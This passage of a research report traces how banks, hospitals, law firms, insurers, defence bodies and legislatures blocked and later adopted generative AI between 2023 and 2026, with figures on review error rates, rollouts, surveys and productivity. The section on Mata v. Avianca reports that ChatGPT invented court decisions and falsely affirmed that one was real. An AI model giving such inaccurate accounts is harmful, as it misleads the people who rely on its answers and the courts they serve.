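| Half | 1.8% | 180 |
| One in ten | 2.8% | 276 |
| None | 3.0% | 300 |

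A better model can make the final result worse if advisers check its work less. If a new version halves the error rate to 1.5% but advisers then check only half of the summaries, 0.9% remain faulty, compared with 0.6% with the old model and careful advisers.

### How well people check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable view of AI. Opening a 40-page report to check one figure also takes an adviser extra effort.

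Experienced people are also misled by wrong suggestions, though less often than inexperienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

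If advisers caught only 20% of faulty summaries, 2.4% of all summaries would still be faulty after review, four times as many as in the bank's plan. The comparison is loose because reading a mammogram is not much like checking a summary. The researchers also invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so the study does not measure how radiologists behave with a real product.

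Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those drafts had too many errors for anyone to reasonably trust them, but reviewers are likely to be less alert when 97 summaries in 100 are fine. *For the record* also notes that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. For example, a summary that leaves out a bond's main risk can look good.

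Careful review also takes time. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, editing 10,000 summaries a month would take 750 hours. Banks adopt these tools mainly to save time, so staff will feel pressure to read faster.

The number of corrections is a poor measure of whether human review still works. If advisers corrected 2% of summaries in January and 0.5% in June, the model may have improved or the advisers may have stopped checking. To find out which, a bank can have independent graders check a sample of summaries that advisers have already approved, or it can plant known errors and count how many the advisers catch. For a medium-tier use, "a human reviews the output" should probably count as a control only if the bank measures the review in one of these ways.

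### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and many rule-based programs. The agencies dropped the annual review, and they now judge validation by its rigor rather than by which part of the organization the validators work in.

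The agencies also said they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. This could matter more than the new definition because, according to Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, but the agencies wrote in a footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything left out, so a bank that stopped testing its research assistant in April 2026 would have misread the change. The guidance may cover a conventional machine-learning program that sorts customer complaints but not a language model that does the same job, though a sensible bank would apply similar tests to both. The new text also keeps the main validation headings from 2011,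 so a bank that had built its language model reviews around them has little reason to start again.

The OCC's November framework filled part of the gap because, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, it treats certain model risk principles as potentially "instructive" for generative AI. The OCC used AI to help draft the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

The agencies had apparently not issued their planned request for information on banks' use of AI by early December. The OCC had promised it "in the near future" in its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the consulting firm CRA still described it as planned on 9 July in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists the September proposal on suppliers but no such request. Two bulletin numbers are missing from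 the list, but both date from before the end of April, so neither can be the request, which was still pending in July.

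## What banks opened to staff and customers, and in what order

The usual account of how banks opened generative AI in 2023 and 2024 fits most of the people who had access by the end of 2024, but it is less reliable as a timeline. In that account, banks started with the uses where an error could do the least harm. Staff got help with drafting, coding and document search, then advisers and call-center workers got tools for answering customers, and uses that dealt with customers directly or made decisions came last. However, Wells Fargo let customers use a language model while other banks were still blocking their own staff from one.

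### The rollouts of 2023 and 2024

The dates and numbers below come from the banks' announcements and press reports. User numbers are for people who had access or were due to get it.

| Date | Bank | Tool | Users | Permitted tasks | Did customers meet the output directly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2023 | Wells Fargo | Fargo | Customers with the bank's app | Asking about accounts, paying bills, moving money | Yes, within set tasks |
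| September 2023 | Morgan Stanley | AI @ Morgan Stanley Assistant | About 16,000 financial advisers | Searching the bank's research and procedures | No |
| November 2023 | OCBC (Singapore) | OCBC GPT | 30,000 employees | Writing, research, ideas | No |
| May 2024 | BBVA (Spain) | ChatGPT Enterprise | 3,000 employees | Drafting, analysis, building small custom assistants | No |
| June 2024 | Goldman Sachs | Coding assistant | Thousands of developers | Writing code | No |
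| Mid-2024 | Morgan Stanley | Debrief | Financial advisers | Meeting notes, draft emails to clients | Only after an adviser's edits |
| July and August 2024 | JPMorgan | LLM Suite | 50,000, then more than 60,000 employees | Writing, ideas, spreadsheet problems, summaries | No |
| December 2024 | Citigroup | Citi Assist and Citi Stylus | 140,000 employees in eight countries | Searching internal policies, summarizing and comparing documents | No |
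| Disclosed April 2025 | Bank of America | Coding assistant | Software developers | Writing code | No |

Bank of America is the hardest of these banks to place. Its customer assistant, Erica, launched in 2018 and had handled more than two billion interactions by April 2024, but the bank has said that Erica does not use generative AI. The bank gave staff their own version in 2020, and more than 90% of them used it by April 2025. Reports of AI adoption at Bank of America could therefore largely describe software older than ChatGPT.

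Citigroup planned to give its programmers AI before its other staff. Wee and Chanjaroen reported in July 2024 that the bank had said it would equip its 40,000 coders to experiment with various AI technologies. The bank was also using generative AI to go through hundreds of pages of regulatory proposals.

Goldman Sachs started with developers too. Only about 10,000 employees had its general assistant in January 2025, and the bank opened it to the whole firm that June. OCBC gave a general chatbot to all its staff at once, after a six-month trial with about 1,000 of them. That trial must have begun within weeks of the American restrictions. BBVA bought the business version of the product that several American banks had blocked.

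### Access and regular use at JPMorgan

Press reports and the bank's own statements put the number of LLM Suite users at 50,000, 60,000 or 200,000. The figures differ because they refer to different dates.

The 50,000 figure, which Confino took from the Financial Times, is for late July 2024. Two weeks later, InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war* (2024) cited CNBC's figure of more than 60,000 and called the rollout the first phase of a broader plan. Quartz estimated that 60,000 was about a fifth of the workforce. The bank was still adding users, so the count may have grown by 10,000 in two weeks, or the two news organizations may have rounded differently.

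JPMorgan said in *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) that the platform went from zero to 200,000 "onboarded users" within eight months of its release in summer 2024. Depending on the month of release, it would have reached that total between February and April 2025, so the figure does not describe the end of 2024.

All three figures measure access rather than regular use. CNBC, as quoted in OODA Loop's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant powered by ChatGPT*, described the assistant as "available to" the 60,000. An onboarded user is presumably someone with a working account, who may have opened it only once. JPMorgan gave a better measure in September 2025, when it told CNBC that about 250,000 employees had access and half of them used it roughly every day. That would be about 125,000 regular users.

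Other banks' figures also require careful reading. BBVA's 3,000 is a number of licenses. Morgan Stanley's 98% is a share of adviser teams, so a team could count even if only one member used the tool. Goldman's million prompts a month average about 22 per person across a workforce of roughly 46,000, or about one each working day.

### How well the usual order holds

Bank executives described a plan to start with staff. At a conference in New York in November 2023, Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of Royal Bank of Canada, said generative AI was not "ready for prime time" in products for clients, and did not expect many customers to get financial advice from a chatbot in 2024. Deutsche Bank was keeping AI out of the software its clients used, and its head of Americas, Stefan Simon, said many banks were "not very hungry to be the first mover". Ricadela (2024) reported the remarks in *Banks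 cautiously embrace AI for internal applications*, written for Oracle, which sells software to banks.

Executives at the conference also said that tools to answer clients' research questions or prepare briefings for client meetings would not be in production until about 2025. Morgan Stanley had launched a similar tool two months earlier, although advisers, not clients, typed the questions. Its assistant fits both the first stage of the usual sequence, because it searches documents, and the second, because advisers pass on what they learn to investors. Morgan Stanley started with this assistant rather than a general drafting tool for all its staff.

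Discover, an American card issuer and bank, also began with staff who deal with customers. A Google Cloud executive told Retail Banker International that Discover started giving generative AI to nearly 10,000 contact-center agents in early 2024. That would put it months before JPMorgan's general assistant. The software summarized documents and searched for answers during calls, while the agent still spoke to the customer. The executive's claim of shorter calls deserves some caution because Google Cloud supplied the software.

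The clearest exceptions put a model in direct contact with customers. Wells Fargo launched Fargo, its assistant for customers, in the spring of 2023. The earliest version probably ran on older technology, because Google did not announce PaLM 2, the first language model that press reports link to Fargo, until that May. But Fargo had a language model well before most large banks gave one to their staff, and it handled 245 million interactions in 2024. The model only interprets requests, however.

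The Dutch online bank bunq released a generative AI assistant for customers in December 2023. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking license, introduced a customer service assistant built with OpenAI, which answered questions about refunds, returns and payments. Klarna said the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company had focused too much on cutting costs, at the expense of quality, and it began recruiting people for customer service again.

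JPMorgan's IndexGPT is a less obvious exception. IMD, a Swiss business school, dates it to May 2024, before the bank's wide staff rollout, and describes it as a tool that uses GPT-4 to create baskets of investments around a trend. According to press reports, GPT-4 produced keywords for a theme such as cloud computing, and separate software used them to find suitable companies in the news. Clients who bought the basket did not see GPT-4's output, but it influenced which companies they invested in.

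The usual order holds best for decisions. No rollout in the table let a language model approve a loan or choose an investment for a client on its own, and the customer-facing exceptions mostly handled routine requests. The order describes the largest banks better than the smaller digital ones. It is least reliable in separating tools that help staff with their own work from those that help them serve customers, because banks opened both at about the same time.

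### Where the 63% figure comes from

A frequently repeated figure suggests that adoption was already widespread in 2024. Kurshan and colleagues write that 63% of financial firms "have already deployed" generative AI and another 35% are piloting it, which they find alarming. They cite a September 2024 Google Cloud post that presents results from the company's longer report, *The ROI of Gen AI*.

That report is based on an online survey of 340 senior leaders at financial companies around the world, each with more than 100 employees and over $10 million in revenue. National Research Group, a consulting firm, ran the survey with Google Cloud between February and July 2024. Respondents had to be "at least interested" in uses of generative AI, so the survey left out the companies least likely to be using it. The 63% combines the 37% of respondents who said their company had used generative AI in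 production for a year or less with the 26% who said it had done so for longer.

More accurately, 63% of interested executives said their company had moved at least one use into production, which could be one small tool in one department. The 35% described as "piloting" combines companies that were testing generative AI with companies that were only evaluating possible uses. Neither group made up more than 19% of the sample.

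Two details in the report raise further doubts. More than a quarter of respondents said they had used generative AI in production for over a year, which would mean they started by mid-2023, when most large banks were still running trials. Some may have counted older chatbots or prediction software. The report also gives 213 as the number of companies with generative AI in production, which matches the 63%, but a chart on speed of launch covers 334 companies, or 98% of the sample, described as having at least one use in production.

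A later survey found far less adoption. Hanover Research questioned more than 400 banks worldwide for Temenos, which sells banking software, and found that 11% had implemented generative AI and another 43% were implementing it, according to Banking Exchange's *Most Financial Institutions Using Generative AI*. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* reported the results in May 2025. Differences between the surveys, rather than a fall in adoption, must explain the drop from 63% to 11% in a year. The Temenos survey covered banks rather than all financial companies, and a bank halfway through a rollout might have answered "in production" to Google's question and "in the process" to Hanover's.

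Google's survey also doesn't show clearly which uses came first. Among the 213 companies with generative AI in production, between 46% and 69% used it in each of seven business functions, including customer service, new products and software engineering. But according to the report, most uses were limited to internal data without personal information, so many of the customer service tools were probably for staff.

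The consulting firm Bain & Company surveyed 109 American financial companies in July 2024 and found that the most widely deployed uses were software development, IT and customer service (*AI in Financial Services Survey Shows Productivity Gains Across the Board*). Bain also notes that programmers were widely using language models well before ChatGPT. Coding may have come early because its tools were older.

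### Keeping older machine learning apart

Many adoption figures cover all AI, not only generative AI. Banks have long used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, to detect fraud and score borrowers. At the 2023 conference, JPMorgan's Teresa Heitsenrether said that the bank would gain more than $1.5 billion in value from AI that year, and that all of the value so far had come from business intelligence tools and more traditional methods such as machine learning, with none from generative AI.

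The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that British regulators published in November 2024. It separates generative AI from older kinds better than most surveys do. The survey covered 118 firms, including 50 British banks. Its headline figure, that 75% of firms already used AI, includes the older kinds. Gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees into one prediction, was the most common type of model and accounted for 32% of all uses. Foundation models, the broad category that includes large language models, accounted for 17%.

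That 17% is a share of AI uses, so it does not measure how many firms had generative AI. Operations and IT had about 30% of all foundation model uses. In legal departments, foundation models made up 29% of AI uses, the highest share in any part of the business. Firms rated 71% of foundation model uses as low in materiality, meaning their importance to customers, decisions and finances, and 12% as high. They rated 62% of all AI uses as low.

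These ratings support the view that firms started with less important tasks, although the firms rated their own uses and the difference from older AI is modest. The survey also found that an additional 36% of firms expected to use AI for customer support within three years, the largest planned increase of any use. Across AI of all kinds, only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

A smaller survey of 23 financial companies, by the trade group UK Finance and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, had similar results. In it, 70% said they were piloting "co-pilot" tools that make employees more efficient, according to FF News' *Majority of Banks Piloting Opportunities of Generative AI*. They expected more advanced uses to take three to five years to pay for themselves.

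### Measured benefits

Banks have published many estimates of time saved but few experiments with a comparison group. The Australian bank ANZ ran one on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, described in *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee et al., 2024). The bank divided engineers into two groups and gave both the same Python programming problems. Engineers with Copilot took about 18 minutes per problem on average, 42% less than the average of about 31 minutes for those without it. The bank could not determine from the results whether the code was more or less secure.

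In a second experiment, Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, gave a coding assistant to some of its programmers in 2023. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) found that those programmers produced over 50% more code than comparable colleagues, but the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff. The amount of code is also a crude measure, since a good programmer often solves a problem with less of it.

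The remaining figures are companies' own claims.

| Company | Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCBC | Trial users finished tasks about 50% faster, including time spent checking | Users' estimates |
| Morgan Stanley | Debrief saves about 30 minutes per meeting | An adviser's estimate |
| BBVA | Employees save nearly three hours a week on routine tasks | The bank's statement |
| JPMorgan | A coding assistant made engineers 10% to 20% more efficient | The bank's statement |
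| Bank of America | A coding assistant made developers over 20% more efficient | The bank's statement |
| Klarna | Customers resolve an issue in under 2 minutes instead of 11 | Company records, with no comparison group |

ANZ's 42% and JPMorgan's 10% to 20% may be closer than they look, because engineers also attend meetings, plan and test. If, for illustration, an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and an assistant cuts that time by 42%, the engineer saves about 13% of the week. Gains on a set exercise therefore shrink when a bank measures a whole job. Someone who saves three hours a week may also spend them on work of little value, so time saved does not translate directly into profit.

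Surveys of executives produce the most dramatic numbers and are the weakest evidence. Google Cloud reports that productivity at least doubled at half of the companies where it had improved. Of the 340 executives surveyed, 152 reported an improvement, so the claim is based on the impressions of about 76 executives, or 22% of respondents. If half of the companies with better productivity had really doubled it, banks could show the gain in their accounts.

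The experiments are good evidence that coding assistants speed up programming. There is no comparable published experiment from a large bank on drafting and document search, the tools most of the new users got. Heavy voluntary use suggests that employees find these tools worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much more they get done.

### How far uses had widened by late 2026

In December 2025 BBVA announced that it would extend ChatGPT Enterprise from 11,000 employees to all 120,000. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* summarizes a global survey from April 2026, which found that four in five firms were using AI at some level, but that a wide gap remained across the industry between experiments and use throughout a firm.

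The British regulators repeated their survey in 2026 and published the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and that 86% used AI. Generative AI made up 56% of their AI systems, compared with a figure of 17% in 2024. A difference that large almost certainly reflects real growth, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one counted uses of foundation models and the regulators warned that the respondents and scope had changed.

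Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of agent.

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

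The 80% figure relies on a generous definition of agents, which includes software that only supports a person's decision and may take no action at all. Forty-six percent of the firms used agents that act within set rules, and 2%, or about two firms, used agents with broad autonomy. Vendors' surveys use similarly loose wording. In a survey for Google Cloud (2025), 53% of 556 financial executives said their organizations were "leveraging AI agents".

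More firms had begun using AI to communicate with customers, but they were still a minority. In the British survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated communications with customers, and 34% did so or planned to within a year. At most 9% used or planned to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater also did not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The restriction presumably applies to newer AI systems, since banks and funds have for decades used conventional algorithms that place orders without a person approving each one.

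## Health care, law, insurance, defence and government

Many regulated organizations outside banking also blocked public chatbots in 2023 and later gave staff a version that the organization controlled. A few, including a London law firm and a French insurer, announced a tool with no known earlier ban. Each field has its own confidentiality duties, which largely determined what an organization needed before it could approve a chatbot.

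### Health care

New Zealand's national health service blocked ChatGPT in much the same way as Citigroup did. A security firewall update cut off the site in the spring of 2023, and the service kept the block while it studied how staff could use such tools safely (McBeth, 2023, *ChatGPT blocked while Te Whatu Ora considers its use*).

On 8 May 2023, a public health service in Perth, Australia, told staff at five hospitals to "cease immediately" using chatbots to write medical notes (Calafiore, 2023, *ChatGPT warning issued to doctors amid calls for national regulation*). It was responding to reports that a doctor had written notes with ChatGPT and that the notes had ended up in the patient record system. The service later said that it supported appropriate uses of AI and had banned chatbots only for work involving patient information or other sensitive material (The Medical Republic, *Ban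 on bot use when patient data involved*).

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals and health insurers may do with patients' information. A supplier that receives this information to provide a service must sign a business associate agreement, as Bricker Graydon's *ChatGPT in Healthcare* explains. The agreement limits how the supplier may use the information, requires it to report breaches, and binds its subcontractors to the same restrictions. Bank regulators recommend similar terms, but a hospital breaks the law if it sends patient data to a supplier without an agreement, even if no data leaks.

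University of Iowa Health Care warned staff that ChatGPT did not comply with HIPAA and that any such tool needed a "proper security review, contracting, and business associate agreement", according to the Becker's Hospital Review article *Iowa health system warns against using ChatGPT to draft patient letters*.

Other American hospitals had already found a legal way to use generative AI. By August 2023, about a year before JPMorgan's wide rollout, NYU Langone Health in New York had a private, HIPAA-compliant version of ChatGPT. That month a music therapist, a child psychiatrist and others practiced using it on a patient record, according to a STAT News story that NYU Langone Health excerpted. Four other health systems, including Stanford's, joined a pilot of software that drafted replies to patients' online messages, according to the consultancy Darwin Research. Microsoft built the software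 with Epic, which makes electronic health records. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, also explored using AI to draft replies and to write notes from recordings of visits. Its chief information officer said a person would check the output in these first uses (Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham creates video with generative AI*).

Researchers at the group tested how safe such drafts would be without that check, according to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*. They had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question for the doctor. Six radiation oncologists wrote their own answers, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's. They considered 82.1% of GPT-4's drafts safe and 58.3% good enough to send unedited. But 7.1% could have harmed the patient and 0.6% could have led to death, most often because the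 draft did not tell the patient to get care urgently.

The 0.6% comes from a single assessment out of 156, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.5%. The questions were also invented, and real patients may leave out more of what a doctor needs to know. When doctors reviewed and edited GPT-4's drafts, the resulting answers were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the answers doctors had written without a draft. A doctor who starts from a draft apparently keeps most of it, including its choice of what to mention.

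The benefits in real clinics were modest at first. Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. The clinicians used the AI drafts for an average of 20% of their replies. They reported feeling less burdened but spent no less time on messages.

Some health services sorted uses by risk, as banks did. NSW Health (2024), the health ministry of New South Wales, ruled out unregulated tools such as ChatGPT for any clinical purpose but let managers use them to get ideas for team events. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, so American hospitals can now buy the chatbot with a business associate agreement, the contract that Iowa required.

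### Law

Lawyers must keep almost everything about a client's case confidential, and they must not mislead a court. The bodies that license them can disbar them for breaking either duty. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. It advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and said that a standard clause in the engagement letter would not be enough.

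Allen & Overy, an international law firm based in London, had started much earlier, in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. It began by testing Harvey, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's models by a startup of the same name. On 15 February 2023, a week before JPMorgan's restriction became public, the firm announced that it was making Harvey available to more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices (Allen & Overy's *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023)). It said a lawyer must carefully review the output.

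About 3,500 lawyers had asked Harvey some 40,000 questions by the end of Allen & Overy's trial, or about 11 each over three months. Many probably tried it a few times and stopped. Harvey's founders stressed that it was used in 50 languages and 250 practice areas, and they expected other firms to adopt it, some one practice at a time, according to LawNext's *As Allen & Overy deploys GPT-based legal app Harvey firmwide* (2023). A bank's supplier reviewers would have had trouble approving such a young company. Allen & Overy had no banking supervisor to satisfy, and its partners, who own the firm, could decide to take the risk themselves.

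In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury, the passenger's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had used the public chatbot for research, and when he asked it whether one of the decisions was real, it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases, and their firm submitted it on 1 March 2023.

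The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and neither could the judge, P. Kevin Castel. When the court asked for copies, the two lawyers who had cited them submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, largely because they did not admit the problem after the court raised it. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool.

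The controls that banks built against data leaks would not have prevented this. Schwartz's mistake was to trust the output, and he could have made it with a private chatbot and a strong vendor contract. LoDuca's signature was supposed to be a safeguard because it certified to the court that someone had made reasonable inquiries. Nobody looked up the cases as a result, though the signature did make it easy to punish the lawyers.

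Law firms were still restricting chatbots two years later. In February 2025 the BBC reported that Hill Dickinson, a British firm, had limited general access to AI tools after detecting more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT in a week. One person can generate many hits, so the number of users was much smaller. The firm's policy already barred staff from uploading client information. After the change, staff had to request access, so the firm could consider each use before allowing it.

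By 2025 the leading law firms had extended their use of AI beyond research and drafting. A&O Shearman, formed by Allen & Overy's merger, announced in April that it was building agents with Harvey for work such as antitrust filings. Citations invented by AI remained common, and in June the High Court in London warned that lawyers who submitted them could face contempt proceedings.

### Insurance and telecoms

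The French insurer AXA built its own assistant, Secure GPT, in three months. The assistant ran on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. AXA (2023) announced on 27 July 2023 that it was available to 1,000 employees, and the company planned to extend it to all 140,000 over the following months. JPMorgan's assistant reached its first 50,000 users a year later.

European data protection law covers the personal information insurers hold and gives extra protection to health details. A company that has a supplier process personal information must have a contract limiting what the supplier does with it, and Microsoft offered such a contract for its cloud service. AXA's chief operating officer warned that open tools could cause data leaks, security breaches and loss of intellectual property, but the announcement does not mention a ban. AXA may have blocked public chatbots without announcing it, or gone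 straight to building its own.

In July 2026 AXA began rolling out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside programs such as Outlook and Word (AXA, 2026). The company called the deployment of Secure GPT, the private assistant it had built in 2023, successful but gave no usage figures. AXA presumably bought Copilot because a standard office product now met its requirements.

Verizon announced its block on ChatGPT in February 2023. US law requires telephone companies to protect records of whom their customers call and when. Verizon's chief legal officer, Vandana Venkatesh, told staff in a video that the company could not control what happened to customer information or its own code once it had shared them with ChatGPT, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. Executives also said the company wanted to "safely embrace emerging technology" (HR Brew, *These companies have banned ChatGPT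 in the office*, 2023).

Verizon later adopted a language model for the staff who handle the most customer data. Reuters reported that by April 2025 Verizon's 28,000 customer service representatives had an assistant built on Google's Gemini.

### Defence

A defence company's most sensitive information may belong to the government. Some of it is classified, and much more is "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but is still restricted by law or policy. Export laws also limit who may see technical data about weapons. The government has to approve the system that holds such material, so a contract that would satisfy a bank would not be enough.

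Northrop Grumman, an American weapons maker, blocked ChatGPT in early 2023 and said it did not share company or customer information with outside tools until it had vetted them, according to Fortune. By then, one employee had been asking the chatbot about programming concepts for months. He wrote the code himself, so he may have revealed little about his work, but the block stopped this use along with any riskier ones.

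Soon after ChatGPT's release, leaders at GE Aerospace, which makes military and civilian jet engines, noticed that many employees were using it. A company executive recalled that they could block the site on work laptops or offer a safe internal tool, and they chose to build the tool (Norris, 2024, *GE Aerospace Created AI Wingmate in Six Weeks*). Lockheed Martin (2024) introduced LMText Navigator to its US staff in October 2024 and kept the data on its own premises. That gives more control than the cloud accounts most banks used, but the company has to buy and run the hardware. Dille reported for the trade publication MeriTalk that a Northrop Grumman executive described using simulation software from the chipmaker Nvidia to monitor equipment. These later plans are harder to compare because they are little evidence about chatbots for office staff.

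On 29 September 2023, the US Space Force's chief technology officer, Lisa Costa, paused the use of government data in web-based generative AI, which members of the force were already using. In a memo, she predicted that the technology would "revolutionize our workforce" but cited concerns about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement, according to a Bloomberg story in Stars and Stripes (2023).

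The pause affected at least 500 users of Ask Sage, a platform that gives access to several companies' models. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, who had an obvious interest in ending the pause, called the decision "very short-sighted" and complained to senior officials that the Air Force had already approved the service. A Pentagon spokesperson had given a narrower account in July, saying military services could temporarily authorize Ask Sage for unclassified, publicly releasable information. Ask Sage was still seeking permission to handle controlled information.

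Members of the Space Force got an approved chatbot about nine months later, in June 2024, when its parent department, the Department of the Air Force, launched NIPRGPT on the military's unclassified network. Officials described it as an experiment and a "critical bridge" while commercial tools went through security checks (Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*).

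This was allowed under an authority to operate, a formal decision by a named official to accept a system's security risks. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), the authority covered controlled unclassified information. Users could not enter classified or export-controlled material, health records, or information that identified a person. An officer could ask for help with a restricted planning document but not with a named airman's performance review. The department logged every exchange, told users to check answers for accuracy, and warned them that harmless facts can become sensitive or classified when a system combines them.

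The Army blocked NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force had approved, from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. By the time the Air Force retired the chatbot at the end of that year, 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it. GenAI.mil, a platform for the whole department, replaced it on 9 December with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to "log in, learn it" and use AI daily (Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The Space Force had told its members just over two years earlier that such tools were not authorized.

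In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The department also planned to put the newest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. A headline the next day reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures conflict if they count the same thing at the same date, so one may be older or may count accounts differently.

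Mazol also said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. That probably understates earlier use, because NIPRGPT alone had attracted more than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force within three months of its launch in June 2024.

### The US House and the British civil service

The US House of Representatives has no outside regulator. It writes its own rules for staff, and each member's office works largely independently. In a June 2023 memo, its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, allowed offices to use only ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, and only for research and evaluation. Staff had to turn on the privacy settings and could paste in only text that was already public (Szpindor (2023), in *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*). Axios'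 *Scoop* (2023) also reported the memo.

Szpindor preferred the paid version for its privacy features, but free users could also keep their chats out of model training. Restricting staff to pasting in public text was the stronger protection, because a leak of that text does no harm.

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives removed the commercial version of Microsoft's Copilot from all its Windows devices and blocked it. The House's cybersecurity office had found that Copilot risked leaking House data to cloud services the House had not approved, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Within days Catherine Szpindor, the House's chief administrative officer, told staff that the House planned to review a more secure version for government customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024).

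Eighteen months after the block, the House announced up to 6,000 Copilot licenses with "heightened legal and data protections" (Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025)). Technical staff had started testing the product that June. This is one of the clearest cases of a restriction turning into adoption, because the House banned and later bought products with the same name from the same company. The models had also improved, but the House had objected to where the data went, and the new version addressed that.

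A Washington Post investigation, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), found that about half of the licenses were in use by August 2026. The House had also cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work. Staff may not enter constituents' information into a chatbot or use one to produce deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Most staff who spoke to the Post did not know the rules, and nobody knew of a case in which the House or Senate had punished anyone for breaking them.

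An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna exposed the weak point that summer by pasting a chatbot's answer, including the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of an amendment. This broke no House rule. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has gone further than the chambers require, with compulsory training and unannounced spot checks. Bank examiners would expect similar checks, but in Congress each member decides whether to have them.

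Fortune (2024) reported in February that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays social security benefits, had banned staff from using ChatGPT and Copilot. At the end of September, government departments began a three-month trial that gave 20,000 civil servants a licensed version of Copilot. In results the government published in June 2025, participants estimated that they had saved 26 minutes a day.

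### Harm, signatures and where data may go

The table compares these fields with banking.

| Field | Who is hurt most by a leak or an error | Who answers for the output | Where sensitive text may go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | Customers, usually financially | The firm and the employee who sends it | An approved supplier |
| Health care | The patient, perhaps physically | The clinician who sends the reply or signs the note | In the US, a supplier with a business associate agreement |
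| Law | The client, who may lose a case | The lawyer who signs | A supplier that protects confidentiality, sometimes only with the client's consent |
| Insurance and telecoms | Customers | Usually the company | A supplier under a data protection contract |
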